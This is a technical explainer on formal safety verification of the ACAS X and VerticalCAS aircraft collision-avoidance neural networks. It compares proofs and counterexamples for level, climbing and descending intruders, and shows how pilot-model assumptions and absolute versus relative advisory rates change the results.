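$$h_n(t) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a_{lo}}{2}t^2 + v\,t & \text{if } 0 \le t < \dfrac{v_{lo}-v}{a_{lo}} \\[2ex] v_{lo}\,t - \dfrac{(v_{lo}-v)^2}{2a_{lo}} & \text{if } t \ge \dfrac{v_{lo}-v}{a_{lo}} \end{cases}$$

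The first line describes a parabola, flown while the aircraft accelerates, and the second describes a straight line. A pilot who accelerates harder or climbs faster ends up higher, so every flight that complies with the advisory is on or above this nominal trajectory. The intruder is in the safe region if, at every moment, it is either more than 500 ft away horizontally or more than 100 ft below the nominal trajectory. Advisories to descend use the same geometry, flipped vertically.

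For example, suppose an ownship descending at 1500 ft/min receives CL1500 while the intruder is level. At g/4, the ownship sinks another 39 ft before it starts to rise, so an intruder more than 139 ft below the ownship's starting altitude is safe whenever the two aircraft meet. If they meet after 20 seconds, the ownship has had time to climb to 344 ft above its starting altitude, so an intruder is safe if it is lower than about 244 ft above that altitude.

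The nominal trajectory also includes the pilot's delay. In the worst case, the ownship accelerates in the wrong direction until the pilot responds, so the trajectory begins with an additional parabola that curves the opposite way. ACAS X assumes a delay of up to five seconds, or three when an advisory strengthens an earlier one.

At any time, the system may keep its current advisory, or switch to another if the intruder is in the new advisory's safe region. A rule like this, with a proof that following it keeps the system safe, is called a control envelope. The proof rests on an invariant, here the set of states where the intruder is in the current advisory's safe region. While the pilot complies, the aircraft stay in that set, and the rule forbids any switch that would take them out of it. No state in the set contains an NMAC, so none can occur, however long the encounter lasts and however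 often the advisory changes. Jeannin and colleagues checked the argument with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine decisions with continuous motion.

The proof covers any intruder with a constant velocity, provided that rates are measured relative to the intruder. It also requires the encounter to begin inside a safe region. No advisory has a safe region if the two aircraft are head-on at the same altitude and too close to manoeuvre.

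### What the safe regions revealed about the score table

The definition above is slow to evaluate because it covers every future moment. In their 2015 study, Jeannin and colleagues derived formulas that need only arithmetic on the current state, and proved them equivalent to the definition. They used these formulas to test each of the 648.6 billion grid points of the ACAS X table without simulating any flights. They counted a point as a counterexample if the table's advisory was not safe there but another one would have been.

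With a pilot delay of three seconds, about 15.2 billion points, or 2.3%, were counterexamples. With no delay, the share was 2.4%. The rest were either safe points or points where no advisory could have kept the aircraft safe, and the published figures don't separate these two groups.

In the case already described, "do not climb" levelled the ownship off into the path of a descending intruder. In a second case, the table gave no advisory when the intruder was 1000 ft above a level ownship, 150 ft away horizontally, and descending at 3000 ft/min. If the ownship climbed for one second before the system told it to descend, an NMAC could follow 24 seconds later, whereas an immediate instruction to descend would have prevented it. The vertical separation in that NMAC was 99.84 ft, about two inches inside the limit. In a third case, the aircraft were closing at 2350 ft/s with about seven seconds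 left, so a second without an advisory and a three-second pilot delay left too little time to escape.

The percentages are shares of grid points, which the designers placed more densely in dangerous regions, so they don't measure how often a real encounter would go wrong. The comparison also excluded points between the grid points, where the system interpolates and can choose an advisory that is not the best at any neighbouring grid point. It also excluded the corrections that ACAS X applies to the scores in flight, for instance near the ground.

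### Safeable advisories

The designers of ACAS X had a more basic objection, that the safe region assumes the pilot follows one advisory to the end, although the system can issue a new one every second. Early in an encounter it often gives a mild instruction, such as "do not climb", to avoid disturbing the pilot, and strengthens or reverses it later if necessary. Many of the supposed counterexamples were early advisories of this kind.

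Jeannin and colleagues therefore introduced safeable advisories. An advisory is safeable if it is safe, or if a later advisory can still make it safe. To test this, they compute the lowest and highest positions the ownship could reach before the next advisory. They then consider the strongest available climb from the lowest position of a climbing ownship, and the strongest descent from the highest position. If either manoeuvre would avoid the intruder, and no NMAC can happen before it starts, the first advisory is safeable.

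In the earlier example, the ownship was level, the intruder was level 600 ft above it, and τ was 24 seconds. CL1500 was unsafe because following it would bring the aircraft within 39 ft of each other. But even if the pilot accelerates upward at g/2 for one second, a reversal at g/3 stops the climb after a total of about 20 ft. CL1500 is therefore safeable in this state, although it would be a strange choice.

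Safeable regions are larger than safe ones, so they produce fewer false alarms. The theorem for safeable regions guarantees that no NMAC occurs as long as the system keeps giving safeable advisories. The researchers designed the regions so that another safeable advisory should always be available, but they had not yet proved this in the 2016 paper. The theorem also assumes that the pilot responds immediately.

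Julian and colleagues used these regions to derive open-loop properties that do relate to collisions. They searched for inputs for which a VerticalCAS network gives an advisory that is not safeable even though a safeable one exists. Reluplex accepts only linear constraints, so they replaced the parabolas with short straight lines that always enlarged the forbidden area, then cut the result into thin slices. This produced 42,032 queries, which yielded thousands of counterexamples.

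Some of these failures occurred because the requirement is strict. The area where only a climb is safeable can touch the area where only a descent is safeable at a single point. A network would have to switch from one advisory to the other at exactly that point, but a network that approximates a table can't be expected to be that precise. Julian and colleagues proposed checking only states where at least two advisories are safeable.

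### From a control envelope to a neural network

Teuber and colleagues generalised this approach in a method called VerSAILLE, which derives the property to check from an existing safety proof. If a network has this property, the proof is guaranteed to apply to it too.

1. The starting point is a control envelope with a proof of the form

$$\phi \rightarrow [(\alpha_{ctrl};\, \alpha_{plant})^*]\,\psi .$$

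If an encounter starts in a state that satisfies φ, then ψ (here, "no NMAC") holds after any number of rounds in which the controller takes an action the envelope allows ($\alpha_{ctrl}$) and the aircraft then move ($\alpha_{plant}$).

2. An existing technique, ModelPlex, turns the envelope into a monitor formula $\zeta_c$. This formula is true exactly when the envelope allows a given action in a given state. It consists of arithmetic on the current state and the chosen action, so one can evaluate it without knowing how the aircraft will move.

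3. The proof also supplies an invariant, written as a formula $\zeta_s$.

4. A verification tool then searches for an input that satisfies $\zeta_s \wedge \neg\zeta_c$, which means that the state is in the invariant and the envelope does not allow the network's action.

For VerticalCAS, Teuber and colleagues took the envelope and the invariant from Jeannin and colleagues' proof for safe regions. Write $N_p(s)$ for the advisory that the network for previous advisory $p$ gives in state $s$. The query asks whether there is a state $s$ such that

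$$p \text{ is safe in } s \quad\text{and}\quad N_p(s) \text{ is not safe in } s .$$

For example, the DNC network fails the check if it ever switches to an unsafe advisory when keeping "do not climb" would have been safe to the end.

If no input satisfies the query, the network is safe for unlimited time. The initial advisory is safe, and the network can replace it only with another safe one. While the pilot complies, the aircraft stay in the new advisory's safe region, so the advisory is still safe one second later and the same argument applies again. Teuber and colleagues prove this in general by writing the network itself as a program $\alpha_g$ and showing that it can replace $\alpha_{ctrl}$ in the formula above.

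The final search is an open-loop check, like those in *Reluplex*, but it can establish much more because its property comes from a proof about the motion of the aircraft. For the same reason, the tool does not have to compute trajectories.

Each previous advisory has its own network, so the guarantee holds only if every network that may take over has passed the same check. For example, if the DNC network switches to CL1500, the CL1500 network must have passed too. Teuber and colleagues also leave out "clear of conflict", which sets no target rate and so has no safe region of this kind. Their guarantee therefore covers instructions to climb, descend or stop doing either, but not a failure to give one.

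A satisfying input shows that the network breaks the envelope's rule. It does not prove that a collision will happen, because a later advisory might still separate the aircraft.

### How Mosaic answers the query

Existing verification tools could not process the VerticalCAS queries. These tools accept linear constraints in a fixed format, with one list of conditions on the inputs followed by alternatives for the outputs. The queries contain parabolas and combine up to 112 different conditions with "and", "or" and "not", nested up to nine levels deep. Teuber and colleagues built a second method, Mosaic, to translate them.

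Mosaic first replaces the curves with straight lines, one set above each curve and one below. It does this once for the whole query and adds the lines as extra conditions. For example, an aircraft that brakes a descent at g/4 loses $v^2/(2a_{lo})$ of height as it does so. A single straight line bounding this curve from above between 0 and 25 ft/s would give 19.4 ft at 12.5 ft/s, where the true value is 9.7 ft. Mosaic uses more pieces than this, and its approximation errors can only add forbidden states. A verification tool can therefore report false alarms, but it cannot miss a real violation.

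Mosaic next divides the inputs into regions that do not overlap, using the new lines as some of the boundaries, and collects all the forbidden outputs for each region into one query. A simple translation would instead run the tool on every combination of conditions, analysing the same inputs repeatedly. In a small illustration with three input regions and seven forbidden areas, Mosaic needs three queries instead of seven. For one VerticalCAS network, the simple translation could produce up to 39 trillion combinations, while Mosaic produced about 19,000 queries.

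The last step removes the false alarms. When the tool finds a possible violation, it also determines which ReLUs are active there. The network is a single linear function for all inputs that activate the same ReLUs, and the surrounding inputs in this set that produce a forbidden output form a counterexample region. Within that region, Mosaic can replace the network with the linear function, which leaves only the few input variables. An exact solver then tests the original curved constraints. The running time of exact methods can grow doubly exponentially with the number of variables, so they would be impractical on all 270 ReLUs, but they work well with three or four inputs.

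Filtering makes the method complete as well as sound. Within the chosen input ranges, Mosaic reports a violation if and only if one exists, whereas cell-based reachability can be inconclusive. The proof for the DNC network depended on filtering, because the straight-line approximation alone would have left false alarms.

### The "if" in each theorem

All of these methods assume something about the intruder. Each closed-loop or invariant guarantee is that no NMAC occurs if the intruder and pilot behave as assumed and the encounter starts in a specified set of states. If the intruder flies differently, the guarantee does not apply to that encounter.

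With VerSAILLE, the assumption about the intruder comes from both the proof of the envelope and the query. For VerticalCAS, the envelope allows the intruder any constant vertical rate, but the query fixes that rate at zero, so the guarantee covers only level intruders. Manoeuvring intruders would require a different envelope, such as one based on the game logic in *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022).

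People quoting the result can easily omit the condition that the intruder flies level, partly because a vertical rate of zero drops out of the equations. Without that condition, the claim may be false, as the counterexamples with climbing and descending intruders show for the DNC network.

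## Results for level intruders

Two groups have checked VerticalCAS networks against intruders in level flight. Julian and Kochenderfer proved that the nine smaller networks are safe when they are used together. Teuber and colleagues checked eight of the nine larger networks and found six unsafe. These results can both be true because the studies examined different networks, started the encounters in different states and used different definitions of "safe".

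The assumption that intruders fly level has persisted since the first work on these networks. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019), an earlier study of VerticalCAS, also assumed level intruders and left others to future work. In 2026, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* still set the intruder's vertical rate to zero for the vertical system, on the grounds that only the ownship took avoiding action in previous studies. This doesn't justify the assumption, since an intruder that takes no avoiding action may still be climbing steadily.

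### The proof for the smaller networks

In the basic case of Julian and Kochenderfer's analysis, the pilot responds immediately with a fixed acceleration, the average of the limits assumed for the score table. This acceleration is 12.2 ft/s² for "do not climb", "do not descend", DES1500 and CL1500, and 13.4 ft/s² for the four strengthened advisories. After "clear of conflict", the ownship may accelerate at up to 3 ft/s² in either direction.

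Under these assumptions, the aircraft are always at least 390 ft apart vertically at τ = 0. The set of reachable cells stops changing 29 seconds later, and by then the minimum separation is 530 ft. The networks therefore also keep the ownship safe from an intruder that stays close horizontally for any length of time.

Real pilots respond with different accelerations, so Julian and Kochenderfer widened every acceleration limit by an amount δ and repeated the analysis until the proof failed.

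| δ (ft/s²) | Minimum vertical separation at τ = 0 | Minimum once the reachable set stops changing | Proved safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 390 ft | 530 ft | Yes |
| 1 | 375 ft | 530 ft | Yes |
| 2 | 215 ft | 510 ft | Yes |
| 3 | 200 ft | 510 ft | Yes |
| 4 | 113 ft | 420 ft | Yes |
| 5 | 101 ft | 420 ft | Yes |
| 6 | 12 ft | Not applicable | No |

With δ at 5, a pilot who receives DES1500 may accelerate at 7.2 to 17.2 ft/s². The guaranteed separation is then 101 ft, only one foot more than the NMAC limit. With δ at 6, the analysis reaches states where the aircraft are 12 ft apart. This may be an artefact of the cell size, and smaller cells might extend the proof but would take longer to analyse.

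The proof covers more variation in how pilots follow instructions than the score table does. At δ = 4, it already includes the full range of accelerations in the table's model for every instruction, such as 8.33 to 16.2 ft/s² for DES1500. The proof covers less variation after a "clear of conflict" advisory. The table's model includes ownship accelerations of up to 10.7 ft/s² after that advisory, but the proof includes only those up to 8 ft/s², even at δ = 5. Covering the full range would require δ = 7.7, and the proof fails at a smaller δ than that.

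Slow responses to instructions explain only part of the lost separation. Between δ = 0 and δ = 5, the guaranteed minimum falls by 289 ft. A level ownship that follows DES1500 at 7.2 instead of 12.2 ft/s² loses only about 18 ft of separation, and one that is climbing at 2500 ft/min when it receives DES1500 loses about 127 ft. The rest of the loss probably comes from the greater freedom after "clear of conflict" and from errors that build up as the algorithm moves from cell to cell. Because all the limits changed together, the published results do not separate these causes.

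### Pilot delay and repeated reversals

Julian and Kochenderfer also modelled a pilot who takes up to three seconds to respond. At each step, they let the ownship follow any of the last three advisories, so the algorithm had to track recent advisories as well as reachable cells. With this delay, many NMACs became reachable, even when δ was zero.

The cause was a cycle of reversals. Suppose the intruder is just above the ownship and the system advises a descent, but the pilot is still following an older advisory to climb. The ownship climbs through the intruder's altitude, so the system reverses its advice to a climb. If the pilot now follows the earlier advisory to descend, the ownship returns to the intruder's altitude, and the cycle can continue until τ = 0.

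ACAS X can discourage such behaviour with online costs, penalties it applies to the scores during flight. Julian and Kochenderfer modelled a cost on repeated reversals as a strict rule. The algorithm counts the reversals in an encounter, and if the networks would reverse a second time, it repeats the previous advisory. With this rule, no NMAC was reachable, even with the three-second delay.

The networks alone did not pass with delayed pilots, so that result applies only to the networks and the rule together. A real online cost would also have to be large enough to act like a ban, because a network could still reverse if its scores differed by more than that cost. The published test covers only a three-second delay with no variation in acceleration, whereas TCAS assumes that pilots may take five seconds to respond to a first advisory.

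A ban on second reversals also works best against a level intruder, whose altitude stays the same. If the intruder starts to climb or descend after the first reversal, a second reversal may be the only way to avoid a collision.

### The verdicts on the larger networks

Teuber and colleagues fixed the intruder's vertical rate at zero and covered the full ranges of relative altitude and ownship rate, with τ from 6 to 40 seconds. They did not check the network used after "clear of conflict".

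| Previous advisory | Verdict | Queries, approximately | Time to first counterexample | Counterexample regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNC (do not climb) | Safe | 1,700 | None found | 0 |
| DND (do not descend) | Safe | 1,800 | None found | 0 |
| DES1500 | Unsafe | 12,500 | 0.21 hours | – |
| CL1500 | Unsafe | 13,100 | 0.26 hours | – |
| SDES1500 | Unsafe | 18,600 | 0.65 hours | 5,360 |
| SCL1500 | Unsafe | 21,800 | 0.13 hours | 11,280 |
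| SDES2500 | Unsafe | 19,000 | 0.17 hours | 5,259 |
| SCL2500 | Unsafe | 18,600 | 0.50 hours | 7,846 |

The proofs for the DNC and DND networks each took less than 20 minutes. For the four networks that follow a strengthened advisory, Teuber and colleagues took 3 to 4.5 hours per network to find every counterexample region.

The number of regions doesn't measure how dangerous a network is, because thousands of tiny regions may contain fewer unsafe states than one large region. Teuber and colleagues report that about 3% of inputs to a cruise-control network in the same paper led to unsafe actions, but they give no equivalent figure for VerticalCAS.

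The DNC and DND networks also have an easier task. According to Julian and colleagues, who designed the larger networks, VerticalCAS is not allowed to issue a strengthened advisory directly after "do not climb" or "do not descend", but it can after any of the other six advisories in the table. Teuber and colleagues published one example failure for each of the six unsafe networks, and in all six the new advisory is a strengthened one.

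Because of these differences, any claim about VerticalCAS must specify the previous advisory. The same altitude, vertical rate and τ may produce safe advice from one network and unsafe advice from another. *Coverage-Driven Verification* leaves the previous advisory out of its operating conditions for simplicity, so its description of the input space can't distinguish the networks that passed from those that failed.

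### A reversal that ends in an NMAC

In the example for the CL1500 network, the system has advised the pilot to climb at 1500 ft/min or faster. The network then advises SDES1500, a descent of at least 1500 ft/min, and an NMAC follows six seconds later.

For example, suppose the ownship is climbing at 1500 ft/min (25 ft/s), the intruder is level 50 ft below it, and τ is 6 seconds. If the ownship keeps climbing, it gains 150 ft before the aircraft come within 500 ft of each other horizontally. They are then 200 ft apart vertically, and the gap is still growing.

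If the pilot follows SDES1500 instead, the ownship accelerates downward at g/3, or about 10.7 ft/s². Its path has four stages:

1. It keeps rising for 2.3 seconds and gains 29 ft.
2. It then sinks, and after 4.7 seconds it is back at its starting altitude.
3. At that point it is descending at 25 ft/s and has reached the advised rate, which it holds.
4. After six seconds it is 33 ft below its starting altitude and only 17 ft above the intruder, which is an NMAC.

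The calculation assumes that the pilot keeps following the reversal. If the system switched to SCL1500 after one second and the pilot responded immediately, the aircraft would still be 189 ft apart at τ = 0. The same correction after three seconds would leave about 104 ft, barely enough to avoid an NMAC. The reversal is a clear error, but whether it leads to an NMAC depends on the next few advisories and how quickly the pilot responds.

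Four of the other five examples are also reversals. The network advises SCL1500 after DES1500 or SDES1500, SDES2500 after SCL1500, and SDES1500 after SCL2500. Reversals also caused the smaller networks to fail when the pilot was slow, but those failures came from repeated reversals rather than a single one.

The example for the SDES2500 network is harder to explain. Teuber and colleagues give SDES2500 as both the previous and the new advisory, but their check considers only states in which the previous advisory is safe. Repeating a safe advisory should not make it unsafe, so the caption may name the wrong advisory.

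### Why the two results do not conflict

The studies differ in almost every part of their design, apart from the level intruder.

| | Analysis of the smaller networks | Analysis of the larger networks |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | All nine, with three inputs and 125 ReLUs each | Eight of nine, with four inputs and 270 ReLUs each |
| Start of the encounter | τ = 40 seconds, or the upper or lower altitude limit | Any state in which the previous advisory is safe |
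| Pilot's acceleration | A fixed value, plus or minus δ | The stated minimum or harder |
| Pilot's delay | None, or three seconds | None |
| "Clear of conflict" | Included, with limited acceleration | Left out |
| Failure | The aircraft can reach an NMAC | The network replaces a safe advisory with one that is not safe if the pilot keeps following it |

Since the networks are different, one set could be safe and the other unsafe even if the researchers had checked both in the same way. Different starting states alone could also produce opposite results. In the basic case, the smaller networks guarantee 390 ft of separation at τ = 0. On the grid used for that proof, the ownship never flies faster than 2500 ft/min vertically, so the relative altitude can change by at most 250 ft in the last six seconds. Every state that the smaller networks can reach at τ = 6 must therefore have at least 140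 ft of vertical separation.

The example with an intruder 50 ft below at τ = 6 is not among those states, because good advice earlier in the encounter would already have moved the aircraft further apart. Julian and Kochenderfer's proof would therefore still hold even if one of the smaller networks made the same mistake there. Teuber and colleagues include such a state because "climb at least 1500 ft/min" was safe in it, regardless of how the aircraft got there. Neither study shows whether the larger networks could lead an ownship into that state from τ = 40.

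Checking every state in the invariant is therefore more demanding, but it covers situations that the other proof omits, such as when the sensors detect an intruder late. A network that passes this check does not depend on good advice earlier in the encounter.

The two studies also treat later advisories differently. Julian and Kochenderfer follow the whole encounter, so a poor advisory does no harm if a later one corrects it in time. Teuber and colleagues judge each advisory as if the pilot would follow it to the end. "Unsafe" in their table means the network sometimes replaces an advisory that would have prevented an NMAC with one that would not. The system may still avoid an NMAC when it runs normally.

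Neither study's pilot model is stricter in every respect. With δ at 5, a pilot in the analysis of the smaller networks may respond to CL1500 at 7.2 ft/s², slightly below the minimum of about 8 ft/s² that Teuber and colleagues require. But Teuber and colleagues' pilot may accelerate as hard as possible and climb faster than advised. When the intruder is well above the ownship, a climb limited to 1500 ft/min may be harmless while a much faster one leads to an NMAC, so a rule that must hold for both climbs will forbid CL1500.

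### The limits of the "safe" verdicts

The proof for the smaller networks covers all nine and any switch between them. It also covers periods when the system gives no instruction, if the ownship stays within the assumed acceleration limits. "Safe" therefore means that no encounter with a level intruder ends in an NMAC if it begins at τ = 40 or at the altitude limits and the pilot responds as assumed.

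For the "do not climb" (DNC) and "do not descend" (DND) networks, "safe" means only that they never replace a safe advisory with an unsafe one. The system may still switch from them to a network that failed the check, such as the one for CL1500. The guarantee of unlimited safety therefore holds only while the system switches between DNC and DND, whose networks both passed.

The result also doesn't cover the last six seconds before the aircraft meet. For τ below 6, VerticalCAS uses the advisory for τ = 6, and Teuber and colleagues did not check whether that advisory is safe with, for example, three seconds left. If the system keeps its last safe advisory and the pilot follows it, no NMAC can occur, but their proof doesn't rule out the system changing its advisory in those six seconds.

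The most important omission is the "clear of conflict" advisory. When Julian and colleagues searched networks of the same design for advisories that are not safeable, they found 3,957 counterexamples, from 9.4% of their queries. The wrong advisory was "clear of conflict" in 2,605 of these counterexamples, about two thirds. When the previous advisory was also "clear of conflict", counterexamples were most common at τ values around 7 seconds. In one published case, the network gave no instruction although a collision was imminent and still avoidable.

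The DNC network produced 438 of these counterexamples, more than any other network, although Teuber and colleagues call it safe. The two findings are consistent because their proof doesn't cover a failure to give an instruction.

Julian and colleagues also found 117 counterexamples in which the DNC network gave an unsuitable instruction, and 200 for the DND network. Approximating curves with straight lines probably did not cause these. When they repeated the search for one network with lines of several lengths, and with lines that shrank the forbidden area rather than enlarging it, they found 1,476 counterexamples each time.

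The starting states explain this better. Julian and colleagues searched all states in which some advisory was still safeable, including those where "do not climb" was no longer enough and the network had to advise either a climb or a descent. A small error in the boundary between these two advisories produces a counterexample. Teuber and colleagues consider only states where "do not climb" is still safe, so the DNC network can pass their check by repeating that advisory. Their proof shows that the network does not make a safe situation worse, but it does not establish whether the network can get the ownship out of a dangerous one.

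## Results for climbing and descending intruders

Teuber and colleagues checked the eight larger VerticalCAS networks. Only the DNC and DND networks passed for level intruders, and both failed when the intruder climbed or descended. The other six failed for level intruders, so all eight can replace a safe advisory with an unsafe one for at least some intruders.

There is much less evidence for climbing and descending intruders than for level ones. It consists of a search that did not cover all states and two published trajectories, one for each network. The trajectories also assume, unusually, that "climb at least 1500 ft/min" means 1500 ft/min relative to the intruder. Pilots receive absolute rates, and some encounters that end in an NMAC under the relative reading do not end in one under the absolute reading.

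### The two encounters

In the first trajectory, the current advisory is "do not climb", and the DNC network replaces it with CL1500, a climb of at least 1500 ft/min. In the second, the current advisory is "do not descend", and the DND network replaces it with DES1500, a descent of at least 1500 ft/min. An NMAC follows in both encounters. The check considers only states in which the current advisory is safe, so each network could have avoided the NMAC by keeping that advisory.

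In the published failures against level intruders, the new advisory was always a strengthened one, which the DNC and DND networks are not allowed to issue. Against climbing and descending intruders, these networks can still fail, because ordinary advisories are enough to cause an NMAC.

In an illustrative case of the first encounter, the ownship is level, the intruder is 450 ft above it and descending at 600 ft/min, and τ is 20 seconds. Under the relative reading, "do not climb" means "do not climb relative to the intruder", so the pilot must descend at 600 ft/min or faster. Reaching that rate at an acceleration of g/4 takes 1.2 seconds. The separation shrinks by 6 ft in that time, and the intruder then stays 444 ft above.

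If the network switches to CL1500 instead, the pilot has to climb at 1500 ft/min relative to the intruder, or 900 ft/min relative to the air, so the gap closes at 25 ft/s. The ownship passes through the intruder's altitude after about 18.6 seconds and is only 36 ft above the intruder at τ = 0. The second encounter is the vertical mirror image of the first. The intruder starts 450 ft below the ownship and climbs at 600 ft/min, and the distances are the same.

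Teuber and colleagues describe non-level flight as encounters in which both aircraft have a nonzero vertical rate. The ownship starts level here only to simplify the arithmetic, and a small initial vertical rate would barely change the distances.

As in the level case, the trajectories assume that the pilot follows the new advisory to the end, although the system could correct it a second later.

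### What an incomplete search leaves open

Teuber and colleagues listed every counterexample region for all six networks that failed against level intruders, but they describe their analysis of climbing and descending intruders as non-exhaustive. Two counterexamples are enough to disprove the claim that the DNC and DND networks are safe against all intruders with a constant vertical rate, but they don't show whether the unsafe share of states is tiny or large.

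It is also unclear how small a climb or descent rate can cause a failure. The proof assumes that the intruder's vertical rate is exactly zero, so it gives no guarantee at 100 ft/min or even 10 ft/min.

The DNC network may have little margin in some states. Its proof depended on removing false alarms, which are states where the network's advice breaks the approximate rule but not the exact one. These states lie close to a real violation. A small intruder climb or descent rate could change the network's scores slightly, and that might be enough to cause a violation. Only a search for violations at rates near zero could show whether it does.

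Computing time may be one obstacle to a complete search. Three inputs vary for a level intruder (relative altitude, the ownship's rate and τ), and a climbing or descending intruder adds a fourth. Teuber and colleagues' bound on the worst-case running time contains the factor $2^{2^I}$, where $I$ is the number of inputs. This factor is 256 for three inputs and 65,536 for four. In practice their method runs much faster than the bound, so the real increase could be far smaller.

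### Absolute and relative rates

Julian and colleagues define the VerticalCAS advisories by the ownship's vertical rate, so a pilot can follow them with an ordinary vertical speed indicator. Following a rate relative to the intruder would also require knowing how fast the intruder is climbing.

Teuber and colleagues acknowledge that both readings are possible and use the relative one for their two counterexamples. The two readings are equivalent for level intruders, so the choice does not affect the earlier proofs.

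To see how much it matters otherwise, let the ownship start level and follow an advisory to climb at $V$ with acceleration $a$, while the intruder starts $h$ above and has a constant vertical rate $c$. If the pilot does the bare minimum and has time to reach the target rate, the ownship's height above the intruder at τ = 0 is

$$D_{rel} = V\tau - \frac{(V+c)^2}{2a} - h \qquad\text{or}\qquad D_{abs} = (V-c)\tau - \frac{V^2}{2a} - h,$$

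depending on the reading. The first formula applies when $V + c$ is positive. The main difference is the term $c\tau$, the distance that the intruder climbs or descends before the aircraft meet. At 600 ft/min and 20 seconds, that is 200 ft, twice the vertical limit for an NMAC.

The table applies both readings to three intruders, with $h$ = 450 ft, τ = 20 seconds and $a$ = g/4. Each entry is the intruder's height above the ownship at τ = 0, with negative values if it is below. For "do not climb", the entry is the smallest vertical gap a compliant pilot can leave. The aircraft pass each other quickly, so this gap barely changes while they are within 500 ft horizontally.

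| Intruder | "Do not climb", relative | CL1500, relative | "Do not climb", absolute | CL1500, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbs at 600 ft/min | 450 ft | 26 ft: NMAC | 650 ft | 189 ft |
| Descends at 600 ft/min | 444 ft | −36 ft: NMAC | 250 ft | −211 ft |
| Descends at 1200 ft/min | 425 ft | −48 ft: NMAC | 50 ft: NMAC | −411 ft |

Under the relative reading, "do not climb" is safe and CL1500 causes an NMAC in all three rows, so a network that switches from "do not climb" to CL1500 fails the check in every row.

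Under the absolute reading, the result depends on how fast the intruder descends. At 600 ft/min, both "do not climb" and CL1500 are safe, because the ownship can either stay below the intruder or climb past it in time, so the switch may be unnecessary. At 1200 ft/min, "do not climb" leads to an NMAC and CL1500 prevents it. Under the relative reading, the network's advice would count as an error even though it prevents the NMAC.

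The first row is still a failure. A pilot who climbs at exactly 1500 ft/min stays 189 ft below the intruder, but CL1500 also allows faster climbs. At 2100 ft/min, the ownship gains 624 ft in 20 seconds and ends up 26 ft below the intruder, which is then 650 ft above the ownship's starting altitude. The gap is the same under the relative reading because the flight is the same.

This holds for every counterexample in which the DNC network advises a climb against a climbing intruder:

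- Under the relative reading, CL1500 requires a climb of 1500 ft/min plus the intruder's own rate. Any flight that achieves this also satisfies the absolute advisory, so an NMAC found under the relative reading can still happen to a pilot who complies.
- Under the absolute reading, "do not climb" is stricter than under the relative one, which lets the ownship climb as fast as the intruder. If every flight allowed by the relative reading avoids the intruder, so does every flight allowed by the absolute one.

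The current advisory therefore remains safe and the new one remains unsafe. By the same argument, every counterexample in which the DND network advises a descent against a descending intruder also remains valid. If the intruder moves in the other direction, neither step of the argument holds and the encounter has to be recalculated.

The same test applies to the two published trajectories. The DNC trajectory remains valid under the absolute reading if its intruder is climbing, and the DND trajectory remains valid if its intruder is descending. The opposite cases are probably more common, though, because a system has good reason to advise a climb when an intruder above is descending through the ownship's altitude, and much less reason when the intruder above is climbing too.

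### Why a perfect network could fail the relative check

Every encounter with a steadily climbing or descending intruder matches one with a level intruder when viewed in the intruder's reference frame. The same advisories are safe in both if they are interpreted relative to the intruder's motion.

The proof for level intruders covers relative rates up to 6000 ft/min and shows that the DNC network never switches to an unsafe instruction in the matching level encounter. Within this range, a counterexample under the relative reading therefore means that the network gives different advice in the two encounters.

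But for a pilot who follows absolute rates, the advice should often differ. "Do not climb" stops an ownship from climbing towards a level intruder, but it changes nothing if the ownship is already level and the intruder is descending. A network that handled both encounters correctly would fail the relative check.

The two counterexamples show that the proof does not extend to climbing and descending intruders, even under the reading most favourable to extending it. They don't by themselves show that the network would lead a real pilot into an NMAC. But no proof rules this out, because under the absolute reading the check covers only level intruders.

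Repeating the search under the absolute reading would require a different query, in which the target shifts to $v_{lo} - v_I$ and $v_I$ varies, but it would not require a new safety proof.

Teuber and colleagues have published the tool, the safety models and the logs of their experiments. The release notes of the archived code, *samysweb/NCubeV* (2024), list no search under the absolute reading. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) addresses a different problem, how to guarantee safe control when a computer calculates with limited precision. As far as the published descriptions show, nobody has yet repeated the search with the rates pilots would actually fly.

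### The earlier search by Julian and colleagues

In 2019, Julian and colleagues had already searched networks of the same design for advisories that are not safeable, and 3,957 of their 42,032 queries returned a counterexample. They report this as 9.14%, but the correct figure is 9.41%, so they probably swapped two digits.

These numbers provide little information about climbing and descending intruders. Julian and colleagues don't state what vertical rate they used for the intruder, but their method suggests it was zero. They build the safeable regions from the ownship's nominal trajectory, and the equation for that trajectory contains no intruder rate. Their queries split the ownship's rate into 100 ranges of 2 ft/s each, with no similar split for the intruder's rate. Their example of the advisories in different positions also has a level intruder.

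Leaving the intruder's vertical rate free would have been worse. The verification tool could then have used an intruder descending at 6000 ft/min as the input and checked the network's advice against the region for a level intruder, so the resulting counterexample would be meaningless. Whether the rate is fixed or free, the search doesn't properly test the networks against climbing or descending intruders.

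Julian and colleagues ran another 143,048 queries to test the straight-line approximation, and these were not about the intruder either. The test examined only the network used after "clear of conflict". It combined five segment lengths, from 0.125 to 2 seconds, with two kinds of approximation, giving ten settings with about 14,300 queries each. Every setting produced 1,476 counterexamples.

The main search found only 456 counterexamples for the same network. Each query returns at most one counterexample, so dividing the forbidden area into more slices produces more of them. The 9.4% is therefore the share of slices that contain at least one violation, not the share of unsafe states, and even less the chance of bad advice in a real encounter.

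Excluding "clear of conflict", the most common wrong advisory was CL1500 from the DNC network, with 47 counterexamples, and DES1500 from the DND network, with 133. Teuber and colleagues later found the same two reversals with climbing and descending intruders. The two searches used different rules and probably different intruder rates, so the match could be a coincidence. Alternatively, the networks may place the boundary between climbing and descending advisories inaccurately, and the proof for level intruders may miss this because it considers only states where the current advisory is still safe.

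### Finding the cause of a failure

A counterexample with a climbing or descending intruder can have four causes. The proof may model the advisory incorrectly, the encounter may be impossible for any advisory to resolve, the score table may be wrong, or the network may approximate the table poorly. Checking the proof model first makes sense because an error there could mean that the counterexample is not a real failure.

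The first test of the proof model is to recalculate the encounter with absolute target rates. This shows that the network is not at fault in two of the three rows in the table above. The second is to let the encounter continue, with a new advisory every second. In the first row, the intruder climbs at 600 ft/min and the pilot responds to CL1500 by climbing at 2100 ft/min. If the system returns to "do not climb" after five seconds and the pilot responds at once, the ownship levels off about 175 ft above its starting altitude and the intruder passes 475 ft above it. CL1500 was still a poor choice, but it causes an NMAC only if the system fails to correct it.

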